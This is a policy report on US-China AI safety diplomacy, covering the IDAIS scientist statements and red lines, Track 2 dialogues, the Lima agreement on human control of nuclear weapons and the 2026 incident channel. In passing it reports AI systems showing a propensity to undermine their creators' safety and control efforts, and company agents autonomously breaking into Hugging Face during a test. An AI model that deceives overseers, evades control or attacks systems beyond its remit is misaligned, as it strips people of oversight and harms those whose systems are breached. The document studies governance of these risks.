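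### Could CnAISDA staff the incident channel?

The US-China incident channel will need people who can judge quickly whether a report describes a harmless fault or an AI agent attacking real systems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions. CnAISDA's members include several of the Chinese bodies most experienced in testing models, and its leaders already know many of their foreign counterparts.

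Some of them have worked on a shared vocabulary. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has held 14 dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to a collection of essays from the centre. Each side has published three reports on AI terms. Shared definitions would help the two governments, which may disagree about what counts as an "incident".

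CnAISDA could not run the channel in its present form. The channel would need people on duty at all hours, but CnAISDA's members have other jobs. CnAISDA also has no authority to make a company report an incident or to speak for the Chinese state in an emergency. Companies might hesitate to give details of a serious failure to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds competing models. American officials would have doubts about CCID's work for the military industry and about BAAI, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

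Under a more workable arrangement, the CAC would collect reports from companies, a government office would contact Washington, and specialists from CnAISDA's members would help both understand the technical evidence. The government would have to give those specialists access to the affected company's records, because CnAISDA has no known power to demand it.

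## Unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western researchers

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying have discussed AI with Western scientists for years, mostly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). These private meetings last a few days, and each ends with a public statement that the participants sign. IDAIS is a Track 2 channel, and the participants hope officials will pick up their ideas. There is some evidence that officials have done so, but most of it has other possible explanations.

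### The five IDAIS meetings

Four scientists started the series: Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation, now runs it. The details below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, from Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

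| Meeting | Hosts | Signatories | Main requests | Reported contact with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | The four founders | 19 | An international process to coordinate on advanced AI | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | 24 | Five red lines | Senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 31 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification | A group of policymakers |
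| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | Measures against deception by AI; red lines that outsiders can verify | Senior Chinese officials |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four founders and others | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse | None |

The group first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Their statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, warned of a serious risk that future AI could escape human control. Chinese scientists had previously signed similar warnings written by Westerners, but they convened this meeting as equals.

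IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the group's meeting in Beijing, replaced general warnings with five things that no AI system should do.

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes building a new system at least as capable as itself. A company that uses AI to develop its next model stays within the line as long as people approve the work, so much depends on how carefully they check it.
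- Power seeking: an AI should not "unduly" increase its power and influence. This is the vaguest of the five, because the signatories did not say how much is undue.
- Assisting weapon development: an AI should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Testers can measure this by comparing what people achieve with and without the model.
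- Cyberattacks: an AI should not carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did act by themselves, so whether they crossed this line depends on what counts as serious.
- Deception: an AI should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. Without this rule, regulators could not rely on tests to enforce the others.

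The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and countries would lose access to world markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. China's binding rules still fall well short of these proposals because they don't require registration before a model's public launch.

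The Venice meeting dealt mainly with institutions. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories wanted an international body to handle incident reports and emergency plans. Developers would prove to their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines set at the Beijing meeting. This is easier to accept than foreign inspection, but a Chinese regulator's approval would not by itself reassure Washington. The scientists therefore asked for more funding for research on verification, or how to check that others keep their promises.

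### Deception and human control

By the time the group met in Shanghai, deception had become its main subject. The Beijing statement had treated deception as something to prevent. Sixteen months later, the signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples.

The researchers asked governments to require safety evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They wanted an international body to coordinate standards for red lines and ways to verify them. They also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, because developers can't rely on finding and fixing every fault later, particularly if the system hides some.

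The statement's title refers to both human control and alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend. An AI that people can switch off might still have harmful goals, and an AI with good goals might still resist correction. Xi has spoken publicly only about control, so his speeches are not evidence that he accepts the scientists' whole account of the problem.

In London the group turned to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected criminals or terrorists with very few resources to have some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds at which a model would need testing and a delayed release, and wanted these written into a "legal compact". They also recommended sharing information about attacks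 across borders, filtering dangerous biology out of training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Loss of control appears near the end of the statement, as one of the risks still ahead.

The United States and China can discuss terrorists without accusing each other, so this narrower agenda was probably easier for both governments to take up. But it left out the danger from companies' own AI agents. Three months later, one company's agents caused the most alarming cyber incident of the year during a test.

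### Which officials heard them

The scientists spent the second day of the Beijing meeting with senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names one executive, Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI, but none of the officials. It says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement".

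This account comes from the organisers, and hosts often express enthusiasm out of politeness. It does establish that some senior officials heard a case for existential risk in March 2024. Without their names, outsiders can't tell whether they worked for an agency that writes AI rules.

In Venice the scientists presented their statement to policymakers. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed it, as did an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator. In Shanghai the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary, on the third day of that dialogue.

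Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also signed the Shanghai statement, as did his colleague Hu Naying. Since they help design tests for Chinese models, their signatures may matter more than an unnamed official's praise.

### Other channels

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has concentrated on military AI. Two foundations funded it, and the participants usually met in neutral countries and kept their discussions private. They had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and be accountable for it, by the time they published Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

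They had also begun a glossary. For the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions each government had already published rather than try to negotiate a common one. Officials can use the comparison to see where the two sides may be using the same word to mean different things. According to an article in China-US Focus, such exercises, along with case studies and simulated crises, are more productive than debates about principles.

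Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two members of the American team who have both worked in government, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) how unofficial talks help officials. Edelman said nobody in government has time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study of every detail. Outside experts can also try out an idea on the other side, and a government that dislikes the result can deny any connection with it. Hass added that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the talks would suddenly advance.

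In 2026 this channel moved towards the same subject as IDAIS. In January Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of both delegations. In February the Tsinghua centre held separate meetings in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. The meetings covered the use of AI by terrorists and criminals.

Henry Kissinger's last visit to Beijing depended on personal trust. The former secretary of state had opened the way for American relations with Communist China in 1971, and Xi received him on 20 July 2023, when he was 100. Kissinger had spent his last years writing about AI, and associates later said he had raised it with Xi. China's official summary covered only relations in general, so Xi's reply is not known from it. That October, Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison argued in Foreign Affairs that the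 United States and China should start working on AI arms control. Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI on 15 November, two weeks before Kissinger died.

Kissinger may have made Xi more willing to talk to Americans about AI, but he did not introduce the Chinese government to the danger. Zhang Jun had compared AI to a runaway wild horse in remarks at the UN two days before Xi received Kissinger. The visit also shows a weakness of relying on personal trust, since no successor could inherit Kissinger's fifty years of contacts.

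Concordia AI connects the two countries year-round. Its founder, Brian Tse, said in *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he had studied AI governance in Britain and advised OpenAI before starting the organisation in Beijing. He also signed the Shanghai statement. Concordia's staff sit on Chinese standards committees, advise officials and help companies write safety plans. They also bring foreign researchers to its forum at WAIC and publish reports in English on Chinese AI safety.

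Foreigners depend heavily on Concordia for news of Chinese AI safety. This is a risk because an organisation that wants cooperation has a reason to stress encouraging developments. But Concordia has also reported the discouraging finding that Chinese companies' protection against loss of control had stagnated.

Senator Bernie Sanders took a much more public approach on 29 April 2026, ten days after the London meeting ended, by putting Zeng and Xue on a livestreamed panel with two Western researchers, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Zeng, Xue and Tegmark had all signed IDAIS statements, so the panel introduced some of the same group to an American audience. It could correct the belief that nobody in China worries about superintelligence. It was less useful for exploring a deal, because Sanders was not part of the Trump administration and the speakers could not take back what they said in public.

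Some newer talks have included officials and companies. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) summarizes an August meeting in Beijing between Chinese government agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society. AI was on the agenda. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues (2026) reported in the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies also held informal talks with American counterparts in the weeks before the September summit.

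### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of these talks often cite the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for such a meeting in 1955, and 22 scientists held the first one in 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash.

In the early 1960s the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to check a ban on nuclear tests, because Moscow saw foreign inspectors as spies. In September 1962 scientists from both countries, meeting at a Pugwash conference, suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December, when he wrote to President Kennedy and offered to accept three of the detectors.

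The governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, the kind the detectors were meant to catch.

The scientists had a deeper influence on missile defence, though it took longer. From 1964 American participants argued that missile defences would worsen the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviet officials found this absurd. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defence was moral and attack was not. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has documented how Soviet scientists kept making the argument at home. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. By then both had satellites to check compliance and good reason to avoid the cost of building defences, so the scientists deserve only part of the credit.

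Pugwash helped produce a partial agreement after six years and a major one after fifteen. At that speed, IDAIS would contribute to its first treaty in about 2029, but its members expected dangerous hacking abilities to spread within a year of their London meeting. The Soviet scientists also had an advantage that Yao and Zeng lack, because several had worked on weapons or advised the leadership on them. In China, most of the people building frontier AI work for companies.

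### Whether wording has reached official texts

If unofficial talks influence governments, some of their wording should later appear in official documents. The best match in China comes from the Beijing meeting, where the signatories warned in March 2024 about AI that copies itself and seeks power. Six months later, TC260 described both dangers in its first AI Safety Governance Framework. But Western researchers had been writing about these dangers for years, so the drafters could have taken them from that literature without reading the IDAIS statement.

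Three months after CAICT narrowed its own benchmark, CAICT's Wei and Hu signed the Shanghai statement, which asked for rigorous tests of dangerous behaviour. Seven months later, CAICT extended its testing to frontier risks. Contact with foreign scientists may have changed CAICT's plans, or Wei and Hu may have been willing to sign because CAICT was already moving towards such testing.

Chinese officials may have taken the phrase "global public good" from scientists and changed its meaning. Xue and his co-authors applied it to AI safety in July 2024, and the Venice signatories did the same in September. A year after Xue's paper, China's official Global AI Governance Action Plan called AI itself a potential "international public good", in Geopolitechs' translation. Calling safety a public good supports limits that protect everyone, while calling AI one supports sharing the technology, which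 suits a government that wants other countries to adopt Chinese models. But Chinese diplomats had long used the phrase for their own projects, so the plan's wording may not have come from scientists.

Other matches are weaker. The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to rein in "reckless competition", and the same phrase appears in the English version of Ding Xuexiang's remarks at Davos in 2025, but he spoke in Chinese and an interpreter chose the English wording. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) repeats that AI must always remain under human control, but Chinese advisers had written this in 2021, two years before IDAIS began.

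On the American side, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Brookings-Tsinghua talks helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. The experts also published their view on nuclear weapons seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of those weapons. The United States had already adopted that rule for its own forces in 2022, so the idea could not have come from the experts. At most, they helped officials learn that China might accept the rule too.

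This record suggests that unofficial talks have mainly prepared wording and identified positions that both governments could accept. In Venice, for example, the scientists asked for incident reporting two years before the two governments announced an incident channel. The Hugging Face break-in more likely explains the timing, but once officials wanted a channel, they could draw on existing ideas about how to build one.

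### The case against unofficial talks

Critics object that these meetings gather people who already agree, and the lists of IDAIS signatories support that objection. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement, and six people signed all of the first four. No one from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of those four.

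Organisers can reply that participants need only take better arguments home, as the Soviet scientists did, not convert one another. The circle of participants has also widened somewhat. The Chinese signatories include the chief executive of Zhipu (now called Z.ai), ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of StepFun, another AI developer. Signing a statement may still change little inside a company. Z.ai's chief executive accepted the red line on cyberattacks in 2024, and in 2026 the company both delayed a model because of its hacking ability and advertised that ability. The objection is still a good reason to invite engineers from the missing companies.

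A second objection is that Chinese participants can't speak freely. They need official goodwill to travel and keep their posts, and none of the IDAIS statements criticises China's government. American senators' staff made a similar complaint about Soviet scientists at Pugwash in 1960. But the lack of freedom can be useful, because if a well-connected Chinese expert accepts an idea after checking with officials, Americans learn something about what Beijing might accept.

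Chinese signatories have also supported positions that are inconvenient for Beijing. In London they agreed that delays matter most for open-weight models, which Xi encouraged in Shanghai three months later. Tsinghua published the statement in Chinese on its website, so the scientists were not saying this only to please foreigners.

Political trouble can still make the talks less frank. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese experts felt deeply worried and disappointed after Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026 that called for slower AI development along with measures to keep America ahead of China. Xiao said the essay made the room for cooperation seem narrower than her colleagues had expected.

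The third objection is that participants could leak information. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, warns that they may spread knowledge that helps others build more dangerous AI, or accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do. Safety methods that also make a model more capable are the hardest case.

Organisers can limit the danger by choosing subjects carefully. Compiling a glossary of published definitions reveals almost no secrets, and neither does discussing how an incident channel should work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* suggests leaving tests for dangerous capabilities to official talks and using unofficial ones to explore new approaches to safety. This is sensible, but most of the best Chinese and Western experts on such tests work outside government. If they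 can discuss only what is already public, they will have little to teach each other about detecting models that deceive their testers.

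## The 2024 talks in Geneva and the agreement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but agreed on nothing of substance. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi arranged the talks when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that they would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons, such as drones, and from the control of nuclear warheads. Experts doubted this, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit, and American law arguably prevents a president from promising one without Congress. In the end, the two presidents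 agreed only that their governments' experts should meet.

The Americans would have welcomed a nuclear pledge. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that they would have given up nothing, because they had already promised to keep humans in control of their own nuclear decisions. But the two governments had hardly discussed military AI before, and even a non-binding statement was an ambitious goal for one summit. On 2 May 2024, less than two weeks before Geneva, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise made by the United States, Britain and France (The Japan Times, 2024).

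### One meeting, two accounts

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, which also included the CAC, the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces. The Commerce Department ran both the American AI safety institute and the controls on selling chips to China, so its presence could be taken as relating to either safety or export controls.

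Neither side expected much, and they issued no joint statement. Each government published its own summary, which left out the other's complaint. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not describe the misuse. In its readout, which Geopolitechs translated, China called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and said it had sternly protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

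Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He believes Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi were sincere in authorizing the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

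This is some of the most direct evidence of what Chinese officials said in private about loss of control, and it doesn't suggest that they feared it. But the newspaper's description of its sources implies that the account comes from only one side's recollections. The Chinese delegation may also have played down the danger to help its bargaining position, since admitting it would have made American limits look more reasonable. The first AI Safety Governance Framework warned of loss of control four months later, so at least some people in the Chinese system took the idea seriously.

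Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he says that the United States sent leading technical experts to Geneva while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. But four of the six Chinese bodies on both governments' lists of participants fund, plan or regulate technology. He may mean that the diplomats did most of the talking.

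Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, accepts that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

### Why no second round followed

The two governments wanted different things from another meeting. In June 2024 Chhabra told a conference that the talks were not a place to negotiate American technology controls, according to The Washington Times (2024). He wanted to exchange views on risk and keep a channel open in case it became useful. Sullivan visited Beijing in August and said the United States would keep restricting advanced technology for national security. So China could expect another session to leave out technology controls, the subject it cared about most.

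The change of administration in Washington then ended the effort. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they favoured a hands-off approach to AI and didn't seem interested. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, and Jacob Stokes write in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the leaders didn't discuss AI in depth and that no talks followed.

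The next official session took place in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. McGuire, who distrusts China's motives, says Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety. This suggests that Washington was mainly responsible for the gap after January 2025.

### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. China's state news agency, Xinhua, made the subject clearer by adding "instead of AI" in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation*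 (2024).

The two readouts differ more in the sentences around the nuclear one. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and that they had stressed developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry's English version mentions neither, only international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Chinese drafters often shorten such texts, so the omissions don't prove that Xi rejected these points. But the nuclear sentence contains the only specific limit that both governments published in nearly identical words.

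The agreement took a surprisingly long time to negotiate. Sullivan wrote that it took more than a year, but said in PBS's *Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) that it took nearly a year. Stokes and Remler call it "a year of grinding diplomacy". All three accounts come from former American officials, who have some reason to make the result sound hard-won.

But China's behaviour in 2024 supports them. The Washington Times reported in June that China had rejected the American position during the Geneva talks, though it paraphrased Chhabra on this point. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. In September a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "blueprint" with a passage on nuclear weapons. Sixty-one countries endorsed it and 30, including China, did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation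 of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*.

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan why Beijing had changed its mind since Seoul, and he told them to ask the Chinese, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The wording partly explains the change.

| Statement | China's position | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear policy, 2022 | Not involved | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision |
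| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Did not endorse it | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

China accepted a much narrower rule than the one it had declined two months earlier. It may also have agreed because in Lima it was dealing with one country as an equal, whereas American allies had helped to organize the Seoul summit. Sullivan also mentions that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing, China differed openly from its partner.

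### What the sentence leaves out

The presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement leaves out much of what happens before and after that decision. People often describe it as broader. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which normally includes the sensors that detect an attack and the networks that carry orders. MIRI says Xi agreed that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons.

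- Early warning: either country may use AI to judge whether a radar signal is a missile, a satellite or a flock of birds. A mistake here could lead a human to order a strike in response to an attack that never happened.
- Targeting advice: AI may choose targets, predict how the enemy will react and rank the options a leader sees.
- Finding the other side's weapons: AI can search large amounts of sensor data for mobile missile launchers and submarines. Chinese military writers have warned that this could weaken China's nuclear forces, according to the Washington Times. A country that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them early.
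- Delivery systems: once a human has ordered a launch, a missile or an underwater drone carrying a warhead could find its own way to the target.
- Conventional weapons: an AI-controlled drone may attack a ship, or even a radar station that also serves nuclear forces, without affecting the pledge. Stokes and Remler ask what would happen if an autonomous ship from one country collided with another country's.

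Automatic retaliation is a harder case. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Washington Times describes as able to launch missiles by itself if an attack has killed the country's leaders. A government with such a system could say that a human made the decision by switching it on. But that person would have decided before knowing whether there would be an attack, or what kind. Biden and Xi didn't define "human control", so it's unclear whether this would count.

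### Six minutes to decide

Suppose a commander with authority to launch nuclear weapons has six minutes before incoming missiles might arrive. An AI system has combined satellite and radar data and reports an attack. The screen shows an accuracy of 99 percent for the system and a recommendation for one of three prepared strikes. The commander spends one minute joining a secure call and another hearing a summary from staff. The staff will need the last two minutes to authenticate and send any order, so the commander has two minutes to think.

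The figure on the screen could badly mislead the commander. Suppose the system catches 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm only once in every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. Suppose also that attacks are rare even in a crisis, occurring in 100 of every million checks. Over a million checks, the system would correctly report 99 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

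To notice this, the commander would need to know how often the system gives false alarms and how likely an attack was beforehand. The original radar and satellite data would also help, but nobody can examine them in two minutes. All three options on the screen are strikes, so waiting looks like a failure to choose. If the commander approves the recommendation, a human has made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires. But the AI system has determined what the commander believes about the attack and which responses seem available, leaving the commander able to refuse but without a good basis for doing so.

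On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported five American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the report because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. If the computer had already combined the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence assessment, Petrov would have had much less reason to question it.

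Human control therefore depends on more than who gives the order. Commanders need a second source of information that doesn't pass through the same AI, training in how the system fails, and permission to wait. They also need more time, and how much they have depends on the weapons. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can absorb the attack and decide afterwards. China traditionally planned to do this, but the US Defense Department has reported that China is moving towards being able to fire back on warning of an attack. If so, Chinese commanders are now more likely to face something like the six-minute problem.

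But a broad ban on AI in early warning might make a mistaken launch more likely, because a good system could spot a faulty sensor faster than a tired officer and give a leader several extra minutes. The American rule addresses the problem better than the Lima sentence because it covers actions that inform the decision. However, an officer could still comply with the rule's wording by approving whatever the computer had concluded.

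### How much the agreement was worth

Biden and Xi gave up very little in Lima. Sullivan called the sentence "relatively low hanging fruit" in the PBS interview, and said on the day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The presidents also created no way to check compliance. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret computers in either country, and could still only establish that a human had to approve a launch. Whether that person would question the AI's recommendation would depend on their training, their habits and how much time they had.

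The agreement is also only weak evidence that Xi fears losing control of AI, because a leader who dismissed the risk of runaway AI could have agreed to it too. Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, and he has strong reason to keep nuclear decisions in his own hands rather than leave them to a machine or a disobedient general.

Sullivan values the agreement mainly as a precedent. It was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, and it showed that they could agree to manage a danger from AI while competing to lead in it. He told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere", and that the greater long-term risk was two nuclear powers that could agree on almost nothing in this field. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons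 laboratory, ranks the agreement as the most significant advance to come out of a modest set of talks.

McGuire calls the agreement on nuclear weapons sensible and important but doubts that it can be a model. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military field where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. An agreement on AI safety would probably also limit how China develops the technology, and he thinks Beijing is far less likely to accept that while it is trying to catch up.

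He is right that the sentence is weak evidence of whether China would accept a costly limit. But some people who want more agreements aren't seeking such limits. Two industry sources told the Los Angeles Times that insiders were advising the Trump administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, like the nuclear agreement, instead of a sweeping treaty. The year of negotiation is useful evidence for that approach because it suggests that Beijing will accept some narrow statements after refusing broader ones, though even narrow ones may take a long time.

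The value of the precedent depends on whether the governments build on it. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. If Beijing understands the agreement the same way, it would extend the idea well beyond nuclear weapons. Stokes and Remler had suggested a less ambitious step that spring, in which specialists would work out what human control means in practice. The specialists could start by asking whether each country requires confirmation from a second, independent sensor before anyone may recommend a launch. Each side could answer without revealing how its sensors work, although the other would have to take the answer on trust.

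## The 2026 summits and the AI incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. During the year their governments resumed official talks on AI and agreed to set up an incident channel. Each government's text on the summit had only one sentence about the channel and left nearly all the details of how it would work to be settled later.

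### From Beijing to Washington

Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, he and Xi agreed there to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan on 19 May and called the leaders' exchanges on AI "constructive". Scholars at Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

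On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that they would be the first on AI under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage, and they expected more American controls whatever the talks produced.

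Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack didn't prompt the talks, but it may explain why officials turned to incidents once they met. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel.

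Chinese readers would have learned almost none of this from the official account. Xinhua's report of the day, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the economic talks in three paragraphs and then says in one sentence that the teams also discussed AI.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", and should work together to prevent its misuse. The quoted phrase sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip sales to China. As he had in Shanghai in July, Xi combined a warning about AI with a request for fewer restrictions.

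China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither government mentioned misuse in its published list of results.

### One agreement in two versions

The White House issued the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The fact sheet's passage on AI also appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of its eight points.

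| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

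The main difference is the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept writing "AI".

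This disagreement is probably harmless for now, since American officials use the new name for the same systems as the old one. It could become a problem if an official later wants a reason not to report something. Most people use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" must involve an exceptionally powerful system, whereas an "AI incident" could involve a faulty chatbot.

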